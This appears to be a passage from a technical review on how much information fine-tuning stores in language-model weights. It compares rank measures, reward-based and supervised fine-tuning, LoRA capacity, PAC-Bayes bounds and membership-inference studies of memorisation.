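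Researchers often summarise the effect of fine-tuning by the rank of the total weight change, which is roughly the number of independent directions in it. Calculating the rank requires only the starting and final weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that the rank means little without a comparison to random changes, so a low rank alone is weak evidence that a run stored little.

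Any weight change can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Some measures count these directions, but stable rank depends much more on whether a few of them dominate. It is the sum of all the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Altaf fine-tuned all half a billion weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different kinds of data, and used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as a random baseline. Ranks are given as percentages of the highest possible rank.

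| Measure | Fine-tuning on instructions | Fine-tuning on scrambled text | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank, based on entropy | 81.6% | 74.5% | 92.8% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared strength | 54.1% | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 4.2% | 43.6% |

By the first measure, the weight change from fine-tuning is almost the same as random noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the total squared strength on average, compared with 0.6% for random changes, though most of the rest is spread over many weak directions. The same pattern appeared in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion weights.

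Stable rank is a poor measure of what the model learned. It was 9.7% after training on instructions, 9.3% on Wikipedia articles and 9.4% on computer code. It was lowest for Wikipedia text with the words in random order, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, and Altaf has no explanation for this. Training on preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.3%. When Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, so that there was nothing consistent to learn, stable rank was 5.5%.

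In another test, Altaf added a random weight change to Qwen3-0.6B, with the same size in each matrix as the change from its real post-training. The effective rank of the full weights changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The real change shifted the effective rank by 0.13% and gave an accuracy of 64.5%. Comparing real and random changes is also a useful check on Gaussian estimates. With equal noise in every weight, the estimate ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2τ²) depends only on the size of the change, so a random change that contains no information about the data gives the same estimate as a real one of the same size.

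Rounding can distort these measurements too. In Altaf's early runs, which stored the weights in 16-bit precision, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, because the training steps were too small to change the rounded values. In the released OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, the reinforcement-learning stage left 52% of the weights unchanged, and only 3% of the directions in the change were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A count of directions for such a run may mostly reflect rounding errors. Altaf's own training runs used models with at most half a billion weights, and the damage test used one model and one task.

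### Comparison of the methods

The table lists what each method needs for a fine-tuned language model. "Above" means the result is an upper bound on the information, and "below" means it is a lower bound.

| Method | What it needs | Type of bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural estimators such as MINE | Many data sets and the weights trained on each | Below in theory, but at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a guarantee | N complete runs |
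| Difference of entropies | The same, plus models that predict the weights | Neither | N complete runs and the extra models |
| Differentially private training | Noise during training | Above | One run, usually with some loss of accuracy |
| Compressed weights | A code fixed before training | Above | One run and the compression |
| Gaussian KL divergence, calculated exactly | A prior, and noise that is really added to the weights | Above, on average over runs | One run and tests of the noisy model |
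| Fisher approximations | Gradients, a prior and a choice of damping | Neither | One run and extra gradient calculations |
| Codelengths against a reference model | A suitable reference model | Neither, unless the reference is the true source | One pass over the texts with each model |
| Sliced score from activations | Labels and a partly trained model | Neither, because it measures a different quantity | About two-thirds of an epoch |
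| Membership guesses on pairs | Coin tosses before training and a held-out partner for each example | Below, at most 1 bit per pair | One run and one pass over all the pairs |
| Rank of the weight change | Starting and final weights, and a random baseline | Neither, because it does not count bits | Singular values of each weight matrix |

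## How much supervised and reward-based fine-tuning store

Training cannot store more information about the correct answers than it gives the model. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the correct answers, while reward-based fine-tuning only scores the model's own answers. This suggests that reward-based fine-tuning stores much less information than supervised fine-tuning, and researchers have begun to test this by counting bits.

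### One bit per attempt

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to the correct answer to a question. A supervised example that contains the answer conveys −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits. A binary reward shows only whether the model's own attempt was right. Because 99% of attempts are wrong, the reward conveys just 0.08 bits on average. This average is highest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

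Thinking Machines turns this into a general limit for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one attempt is

update = s × A

where s is the gradient of the attempt's log probability and A is its score. Let R be the rule that decides the rewards, such as a list of correct answers that the model never sees. The model writes the attempt itself, so given the history of the run, s contains no information about R. Any such information must come through A:

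I(update; R | history) ≤ I(A; R | s, history) ≤ H(A)

If the score depends only on a binary reward, its entropy H(A) is at most 1 bit. A GRPO score also depends on the other attempts in its group, but the k rewards in a group of k attempts determine all the group's scores, so the group conveys at most k bits. By the chain rule, a whole run can store at most as many bits about R as it has attempts.

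In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from the MATH data set, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards could convey at most about 320,000 bits. Earlier work on factual knowledge estimated that models can store 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the 3 million weights of a rank-1 adapter could hold 6 million bits, so the rewards could fill only about 5% of the adapter. Supervised text usually has a loss of about 1 bit per token, so if each problem came with a 300-token solution, the solutions could convey about 3 million bits and fill half the adapter.

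The training results fit this estimate. In reward-based training, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. In supervised training on large data sets, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of updates that depended on their rank.

Both totals are upper limits, and the true amounts may be far lower. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, it contains at most 10 bits, so 32 attempts can't reveal 32 bits about it. One bit per token is what a model would need to memorise the entire data set. Thinking Machines notes that learning patterns that also apply to new data takes less.

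### What the limit leaves out

The one-bit limit covers only information that must pass through the rewards to reach the weights, so it does not cover the prompts. If a prompt contains a patient's medical record, the gradient s depends on the text of that record, and an update can store many bits about it after a single attempt. The number of attempts is therefore not an upper bound on I(W;S) when the training set S includes the prompts.

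Richer feedback also raises the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can convey 3.3 bits and a 16-bit reward 16 bits, while a written comment of 1,024 tokens could convey up to 17,600 bits. That maximum assumes that all 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely at every position. At 1 bit per token, the comment would convey about 1,000 bits. Thinking Machines notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning also train the model to predict what it observes.

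### The capacity of a LoRA adapter

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can hold by training adapters on random strings of 704 bits each, the method that earlier work used for whole models. A pretrained model encodes these strings inefficiently because it assigns more probability to ordinary text. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits per string, so the adapter must save 364 bits before the measure counts anything as memorised.

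The main experiments used a small model with 2.2 million weights. Its MLP layers process each token position separately, while its attention layers combine information from different positions. The table shows capacity after 256,000 updates.

| What the run trained | Number of weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
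| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Prompt tuning (190 trained input vectors) | 36,000 | 0.19 |

LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight, less than full fine-tuning. Two checks suggest that these figures are close to the limit for this training method. Training the rank-5 adapter on four times as many strings raised its total storage only from 109,000 to 121,000 bits, and late in training, doubling the number of updates added only 2% to 7%. Stopping at 16,000 updates would have lowered the measurements by 14% to 34%. The adapters showed almost no memorisation of strings outside the training set, less than 0.25 bits per string.

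Capacity depends on which layers an adapter modifies as well as on its number of weights. With about the same number of weights, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per weight and the attention adapter stored 0.53, although the attention adapter there was sensitive to the learning rate. MLP adapters may store more because they change the model's internal state at a position directly, whereas attention adapters work through averages over earlier positions.

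The frozen model also affects how much an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight on a model with random weights, against 2.80 on the same model after pretraining. The gap came from the random model's weak output layer rather than its lack of pretrained features. The layer was so weak that no adapter could raise any token's probability above about 2%, which limited the saving to about half of the 11 bits per token. Training one extra number that multiplied all the outputs removed this limit and raised capacity on the random model to 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than the 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition.

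For larger pretrained models, the team measured only rank-1 adapters and a few others, and trained them for less time. Rank-1 adapters reached 2.53 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both figures were still rising. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights of its own. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of incompressible data.

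### Codelength savings on training and held-out answers

Ordinary fine-tuning may not use all this capacity. To measure how much it uses, Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and GRPO in separate runs, on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Each run made three passes through the problems, and GRPO sampled eight attempts per problem on each pass. Before this training, the model solved 77% of new problems. SFT raised this to between 93.5% and 96%, and GRPO raised it to 94%.

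There is no exact reference model for such answers, so the team compared training answers with held-out ones. Let w be the number of bits that fine-tuning saves on an answer, meaning its codelength under the original model minus its codelength under the fine-tuned one. With equal numbers of training and held-out answers, the measure is

G = (sum of w over training answers) − (sum of w over held-out answers)

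Learning to add shortens the codes for both sets, so this effect largely cancels out, while information about individual training problems shortens only the training set's codes.

Because the two sets might also differ in difficulty, Tan and colleagues trained control adapters on 2,000 other additions and calculated G for them on the same two sets. The controls had seen neither set, so their G measures how much of the difference arises without any stored examples.

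| Method | G | G of the controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 bits | 22 bits | about 193 bits |
| GRPO | 113 bits | 55 bits | about 57 bits |

At about the same accuracy, SFT therefore stored roughly three times as much example-specific information as GRPO. The ratio is imprecise because each figure is an average over three runs, and the spread between runs implies a standard error of about 23 bits for the SFT difference and 9 bits for the GRPO difference. Both amounts are tiny compared with the capacity of the adapter, whose 2.2 million weights could hold over 4 million bits at 2 bits each. SFT stored 193 bits, or about 0.1 bits per training answer.

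Dividing G by the number of training answers gives the amount by which fine-tuning widened the generalisation gap in loss. For SFT, the gap grew by 0.1 bits per answer after subtracting the controls. A correlation between G and this increase would not be evidence that stored information causes overfitting, because they are the same quantity on different scales. G also rises if the model gets worse at held-out answers without storing anything more about the training set. It counts only the answers, so it excludes anything the adapter stored about the wording of the prompts.

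Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for the part that G cancels out:

EDL = Σᵢ (codelength of answer i just before training on it) − n × (final codelength per new answer)

Suppose that encoding 1,000 answers takes 1,500 bits when the model first encounters them, and the final model needs 0.9 bits for each new answer. The excess description length (EDL) is then 1,500 − 900 = 600 bits. If the answers are random coin tosses, they take 1,000 bits at first, and new tosses still take at least 1 bit each after training. EDL is then zero or negative, even if the model has memorised every toss. EDL therefore measures how much the model learned that helps on new data, and a high value is not a sign of overfitting.

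### Why GRPO stored anything

The model already solved most of the addition problems, so it often wrote the correct sum and received a reward. Because a rewarded attempt contains the full answer, the update only had to raise the probability of an answer the model could already produce.

The one-bit limit does not explain why GRPO stored less than SFT here. GRPO made 48,000 attempts, so the limit was 48,000 bits. A sum of two three-digit numbers takes one of about 1,800 values and contains at most 10.8 bits, so all 2,000 answers together contain less than 22,000 bits, and the rewards could in principle have conveyed all of them. The difference must come from how the two methods use their data, and perhaps from the settings. SFT's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and the GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model. Tan and colleagues chose standard settings for each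 method, so the experiment compares two common training setups and does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Planted secrets

The difference was much larger for information that the model could not guess. In another task by Tan and colleagues, the model had to copy one field from an invented personnel record in the prompt. Some training examples instead asked for a code that was not in the prompt, so the model could answer only if it had stored the code. These codes were random two-digit codes (6.6 bits each) and eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each). Both methods reached 100% accuracy on ordinary records.

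| Secret | Times in the training set | Stored by SFT | Stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 4 | 5.4 of 6.6 bits | 0 |
| Two digits | 16 or 64 | Nearly all | 0 |
| Eight digits | 1 | 4.5 of 26.4 bits | 0 |
| Eight digits | 4 | 18.9 of 26.4 bits | 0 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 23.8 of 26.4 bits | 0 |

Overall, SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. GRPO never sampled a correct eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one.

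The two-digit result is more surprising, because someone who remembered every failure could find a two-digit code within 100 guesses, and GRPO made 1,536 attempts at each secret that appeared 64 times. Up to 10 of those attempts were correct. But GRPO learns nothing from the rewards of a group in which every attempt is wrong, so it cannot rule out wrong guesses. It learned only slightly from the few groups that contained a correct attempt. The codelength of the secret with 10 correct attempts fell by 0.48 bits, compared with 0.10 bits for secrets that the model never guessed. The table shows these changes as zero because the codelength started at about 9.1 bits, and the measure counts a reduction only once the codelength is below 6.6 bits.

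*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a study that found little sign of models memorising the data used for reinforcement learning. However, text memorised in an earlier fine-tuning stage usually remained memorised after reinforcement learning, so a final reward-based stage is not a reliable way to erase secrets.

Tan and colleagues tested only one model, with half a billion weights, on two artificial tasks, and used an all-or-nothing reward. GRPO might store secrets if the model sampled them more often, for example because they appear in the prompts or are easy to guess. They also measured the accuracy of the two methods on only 200 held-out problems, so they could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

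### A useful change in 26 bytes

If rewards mostly strengthen what a model can already do, a very small change to the weights might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small it can be. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has millions of weights, so they designed a smaller one called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a low-rank approximation of the frozen matrix W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many layers can share these numbers, so a single trained number can adjust the whole model.

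GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes, and to 95% by training 120. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's main text gives the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as 76%, while a results table gives 88.2%. If the second figure is correct, GRPO with 13 parameters added about 3 percentage points rather than 15, and SFT made the model worse.

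A run on 8,523 harder problems gives clearer evidence. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Trained numbers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2% |

The 13 numbers provided about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 numbers provided 87%.

A 26-byte adapter can store at most 208 bits, or 144 nats, about its training data. For the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, Xu and Raginsky's theorem then limits the expected gap between training and test accuracy to 0.098. This is an informative bound for a model with 7 billion weights, but it requires that the pretrained model had not already seen the problems. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples.

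Their explanation is that the model already had the knowledge needed for the task, and training only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. If a model already uses 1,000 approaches equally often, picking out the best one takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Teaching it a new approach could take far more. Consistent with this explanation, larger models came close to full fine-tuning with fewer trained numbers. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to tasks that depend on new facts.

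### The dispute over inefficiency

Toby Ord takes a pessimistic view of the one-bit limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During most of pretraining, a model can learn roughly 3 bits from each token. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, and an agent working on a long task may write a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1 million times less information for the same amount of computing. A reward provides even less information when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

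Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model within a few hundred updates, even though each reward carries only a few bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues that this is possible because those bits are all about success at the task. A worked solution contains many more bits, but most of them concern details such as wording, and the supervised loss doesn't distinguish the details that matter from the rest. With rewards, features that lead to success keep receiving positive scores, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many attempts.

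Critics of the inefficiency argument also compare reward-based training with supervised training on the model's own successful attempts. The supervised method has a loss on every token, so counting bits per token would favour it, yet it often does worse in practice. This is a good argument against counting tokens, but it is consistent with the one-bit limit. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts the checker accepted, which is at most one bit per attempt.

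Ord accepts that some bits are more useful than others, and that an upper limit on information does not show how much a model learns. He suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because a low information rate limits the breadth of learning rather than its depth, so a model can become very good at the tasks it trains on but gains little elsewhere. The 26-byte adapters are consistent with this, since they greatly improved performance on one kind of task. They also weaken any argument that a small amount of information means a small change in behaviour.

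### Compression bounds for reward-trained models

Since a useful change can fit in so few bits, PAC-Bayes bounds can give meaningful guarantees for models trained with rewards. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, produced the first such bounds for models with billions of weights. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a teacher with rewards, using an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter.
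2. Train a student with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher's probabilities show it at every token how to improve. This is called on-policy distillation.
3. Round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels and compress the result.

The bound counts only the size of the final file. The teacher can have any number of weights, because the proof does not depend on how the student was trained.

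Let C be the size of the file in bits, m the number of training prompts, and n the number of attempts used to measure accuracy on each prompt. To save computing, the team measured accuracy on a random sample of m₀ training prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on new prompts ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2m)] − √[ln(3/δ) / (2m₀)]

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for a single adapter chosen in advance, but training picks one adapter out of many, so the inequality has to hold for all of them at once. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all possible adapter files, giving a file of C bits a share of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. A longer file gets a smaller share and so needs a wider margin. The factor 1/√n covers the randomness in the model's attempts. To separate this randomness from the weights, the proof treats each attempt as adding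 random noise to the model's token scores and choosing the highest, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

Zhu, Alur and Kang applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B in four areas, with n = 64, m₀ = 4,096 and δ = 0.05. The last column of the table comes from putting their figures into the formula.

| Area | Training prompts | Size of adapter | Margin below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
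| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's accuracy on its training prompts. It is also 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy, so overfitting cannot explain the whole improvement. Every adapter takes up less than a kilobyte. The mathematics adapter can store at most 0.017 bits per training prompt, including both general skills and details of individual problems.

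The compressed students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the guarantee applies only to the students. Training the tiny adapter with rewards instead of a teacher lowered the bound by about 15% on average. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same model was too large to give any useful bound.

The guarantee covers new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Nobody has shown that the method works for much larger models. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds centred on pretrained weights, the guarantee could fail if the pretraining data contained the training prompts, many of which come from public collections.

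Testing on held-out prompts still gives a tighter guarantee. With 4,096 prompts, the margin is 1.9 points at the same confidence, and the method also works for the uncompressed teacher.

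## Whether higher readings go with overfitting in practice

A measure of stored information can work as a warning sign even if it is a poor estimate of the generalisation gap's size, as long as it is higher for runs that overfit more. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a simple example, in which the training set is n draws from two equally likely examples. Mutual-information bounds on the gap shrink like 1/n, while the true gap shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.05 and the true gap is about one in a million. Both fall as n grows, so the bound would still correctly rank two training sets of different sizes.

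Researchers also define overfitting in two ways. Some measure the gap between performance on the training data and on held-out data, while others say that overfitting begins when held-out loss or accuracy starts to get worse. The gap can widen for many updates before that happens, so a model with a given reading can be overfitting by the first criterion but not by the second.

### Weight information in small image networks

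The most direct test is in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, where Wang and colleagues estimated the information in a network's weights as n·δᵀFδ. Here δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. They varied one factor at a time and compared the estimate with the gap between training and test accuracy.

| What changed | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden units | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Wider networks had lower estimates and smaller gaps |
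| Share of wrong labels | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | More wrong labels raised both |
| Number of images, all with random labels | CIFAR-10 | More images lowered both |
| Batch size | Not stated with the result | Both were lowest at a batch size of 16 |

For the random labels, the gap must have shrunk, as the caption says, because training accuracy fell while test accuracy stayed at 10%. The paper's text incorrectly says that the gap grew. In the test of width, the size of the weights rose while the gap fell, so the information estimate was a better guide to the gap than weight size. The evidence consists of charts, and the main text gives no correlation coefficient.

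Over the course of a run, the estimate surged in the first iterations, fell slowly for most of training, and in some runs rose again at the end. Wang and colleagues call the long decline a compression phase and interpret the final rise as overfitting. But they compute F from the training labels, a shortcut that lowers the estimate as the network fits those labels, even if the weights lose no information. The published algorithm also averages gradients over a batch before squaring them, so changing the batch size can change the estimate for the same weights.

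Wang and colleagues also trained a larger network, VGG, with the information estimate as a penalty. This raised test accuracy from 77.0% to 80.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.1% to 56.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units to reduce overfitting, reached 79.0% and 52.3%. The penalised network also had the lowest information estimate.

Penalising a measure during training can improve test performance even if a high reading of that measure is an unreliable sign of overfitting. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give the size of the weights as an example. Penalising large weights often improves test performance, but in many networks one can double the weights in one layer and halve them in the next without changing any prediction. The size of the weights can therefore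 vary widely between networks that generalise equally well. Similarly, *Learning to Think* lost accuracy without its compression penalty, but that result doesn't show whether higher readings of the penalised measure go with overfitting.

### Correlation studies of thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Their main set contained 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each, including learning rate, batch size, depth and width. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap between training and test performance.

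They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. They also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
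| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Fisher–Rao metric | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| True gap with random noise of 0.02 added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when one disturbs the weights. The PAC-Bayes bound ranked about 65% of pairs correctly, which is better than chance, but it would be a poor way to detect overfitting in a single run. When Jiang and colleagues removed the size of the weights from the bound and kept only the noise the weights tolerate, the results changed little.

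Distance from the starting weights did worse than chance. Networks that had moved further tended to have smaller generalization gaps, even among those trained without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. This counts against the simplest Gaussian estimate, ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2τ²) with a fixed τ, because it ranks networks by distance alone. But these networks started from random weights, and distance from a pretrained model could behave differently. The Fisher–Rao metric barely beat chance. It has the form wᵀFw, like the estimate in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, but uses the whole weights w instead of their change.

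Jiang and colleagues also explain why small experiments can mislead. Adding random labels changes the data in a way that rarely happens in practice. If only the width or the batch size varies, that setting may affect both the measure and the gap, without either affecting the other. The tests in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* relied on these kinds of changes.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the poor scores came partly from combining sharpness and complexity in one number. In the Gaussian formula, the distance in the numerator is a kind of complexity, and the noise τ that the model tolerates reflects its sharpness. The researchers measured the two separately and made a prediction about two networks only when one was lower on both. For four groups of CIFAR-10 networks, the best pair of measures was sharpness under large disturbances and the "function norm", the size of the network's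 outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Predictions from this pair were wrong in at most 3.4% of these comparisons. For one kind of CIFAR-100 network, they were wrong 31.3% of the time.

When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of four designs, the function norm was wrong in 2.1% of comparisons and the size of the weights in 29.9%. They treat the function norm as a rough substitute for a KL divergence between predictions, so this result supports measuring information from a model's predictions rather than its raw weights. But the method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex, and an overfitting alarm would have to handle those cases too.

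All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. No published study appears to have tested whether the information in a language model's weights predicts its generalisation gap across many runs. Recent work on language models measures information in their activations instead. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracks the information between inputs and activations during the pretraining of models with up to 32 billion weights. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) measures how much the activations in each layer reveal about the next token, and links a pattern in the middle layers to a trade-off between generalisation and memorisation. Activations reflect how a model processes a text, so the information in them can change without a matching change in what the weights store about the training set.

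### Memorisation before held-out performance gets worse

Studies of fine-tuned language models mostly measure signs of memorisation instead of counting the information stored in the weights. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights for up to eight epochs. Each run used at most 5,000 examples from tasks such as summarisation and question answering. After every epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training text and checked whether it produced the next 20 tokens exactly.

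Word-for-word memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation loss or the task score was at its best, so stopping training at the first sign of it would often have produced a worse model. Models chosen for their task score had memorised less than those chosen for their validation loss. The same amount of memorisation could therefore come after the epoch with the best task score but before the one with the best validation loss.

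Slack and Al Moubayed use partial copying to decide when to stop training. Their score is the percentage of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true ending that also appear in the model's output, in any order. Texts that the model memorised usually had raised scores one epoch before. Their rule stops training when the average score on the training set passes 20%.

| Model | Memorised without the rule | Memorised with the rule | Loss of task performance |
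|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 18.0% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 21.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.9% |

The rule cut memorisation by more than half and reduced performance by an average of 7.8%. Slack and Al Moubayed describe this loss as minimal, but it is large if the only aim is accuracy. A penalty on copied sequences during training did better, with 5.5% memorised on average and a 5.0% loss of performance. The rule is useful for protecting private text, but it signals overfitting too early, at least if overfitting means that held-out performance has started to fall.

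Two studies from 2022 had already found memorisation without overfitting in this sense. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models memorised a greater share of the training data before the validation loss first rose. But the study counted a token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction for it was correct, so its measure is ordinary training accuracy. A larger model may score higher simply because it is better at predicting text in general.

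In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues used membership inference, which is more specific to individual texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and emails. To identify training texts, they compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. They chose a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 10% of unseen texts, and measured the share of training texts it correctly flagged.

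After an initial phase of learning, the attack kept finding more training texts while the validation loss stayed almost level and the generalisation gap was stable. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that example-specific information widens the gap, because the gap is an average over texts, while the attack counts how many texts pass a threshold. Suppose half the training texts have a loss 0.2 lower than similar unseen texts and the other half have no advantage. The gap is then 0.1, and an attack with a threshold of 0.05 finds half the texts. If further training makes the advantage 0.1 for every text, the gap is still 0.1, but the attack finds all of them.

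Which weights were trained also made a large difference. When Mireshghallah and colleagues trained only the last layer of GPT-2, the attack identified 81.6% of the Wikipedia training texts, compared with 19.2% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changed three times as many weights, but the validation perplexities were close, at 23.9 for last-layer training and 23.1 for full fine-tuning.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They compared a LoRA adapter with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few vectors placed before the input. The table shows results on Wikipedia text after five epochs, before the validation loss had begun to rise. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score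 than a randomly chosen unseen one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Attack AUC | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.889 | 9.03 |
| LoRA | 0.787 | 8.27 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.478 | 7.96 |

Prompt tuning gave the best predictions of the three, and the attack could not identify the texts used for tuning. So good performance on this task did not require storing much about individual texts. Tan and colleagues likewise found that SFT stored about three times as much as GRPO at similar accuracy.

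Results from later epochs give more support to using memorisation as a warning of overfitting. When Hou and colleagues continued training to 15 epochs, validation loss eventually rose in the LoRA and last-layer runs, which had high attack scores early on, but not in the prompt-based runs. High scores at epoch five therefore came before overfitting, as judged by validation loss. However, the methods compared are very different, so this does not show that the score could be used to predict which of two LoRA runs would overfit first.

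### Membership success and the generalisation gap

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski directly compared attack success with the gap. They fine-tuned all 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL on news articles from the XSum data set and tested the attack on 1,000 training texts and 1,000 unseen ones.

Their attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. At each one, it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log probability of the correct token. The attack's score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. These positions are informative because the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Training therefore raises the logit more strongly when p is low, but only for texts in the training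 data.

The AUC rose from 0.895 after the first epoch to 0.957 after the third. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found 54.1% of training texts after one epoch and 90.2% after three. The gap between training and test loss also grew at each checkpoint.

Ilić and colleagues say that three checkpoints are too few for a statistical conclusion. A random ordering of the three AUC values would match the order of the gaps one time in six. More checkpoints from the same run would not be enough either, because almost anything that grows with training time would correlate with the gap.

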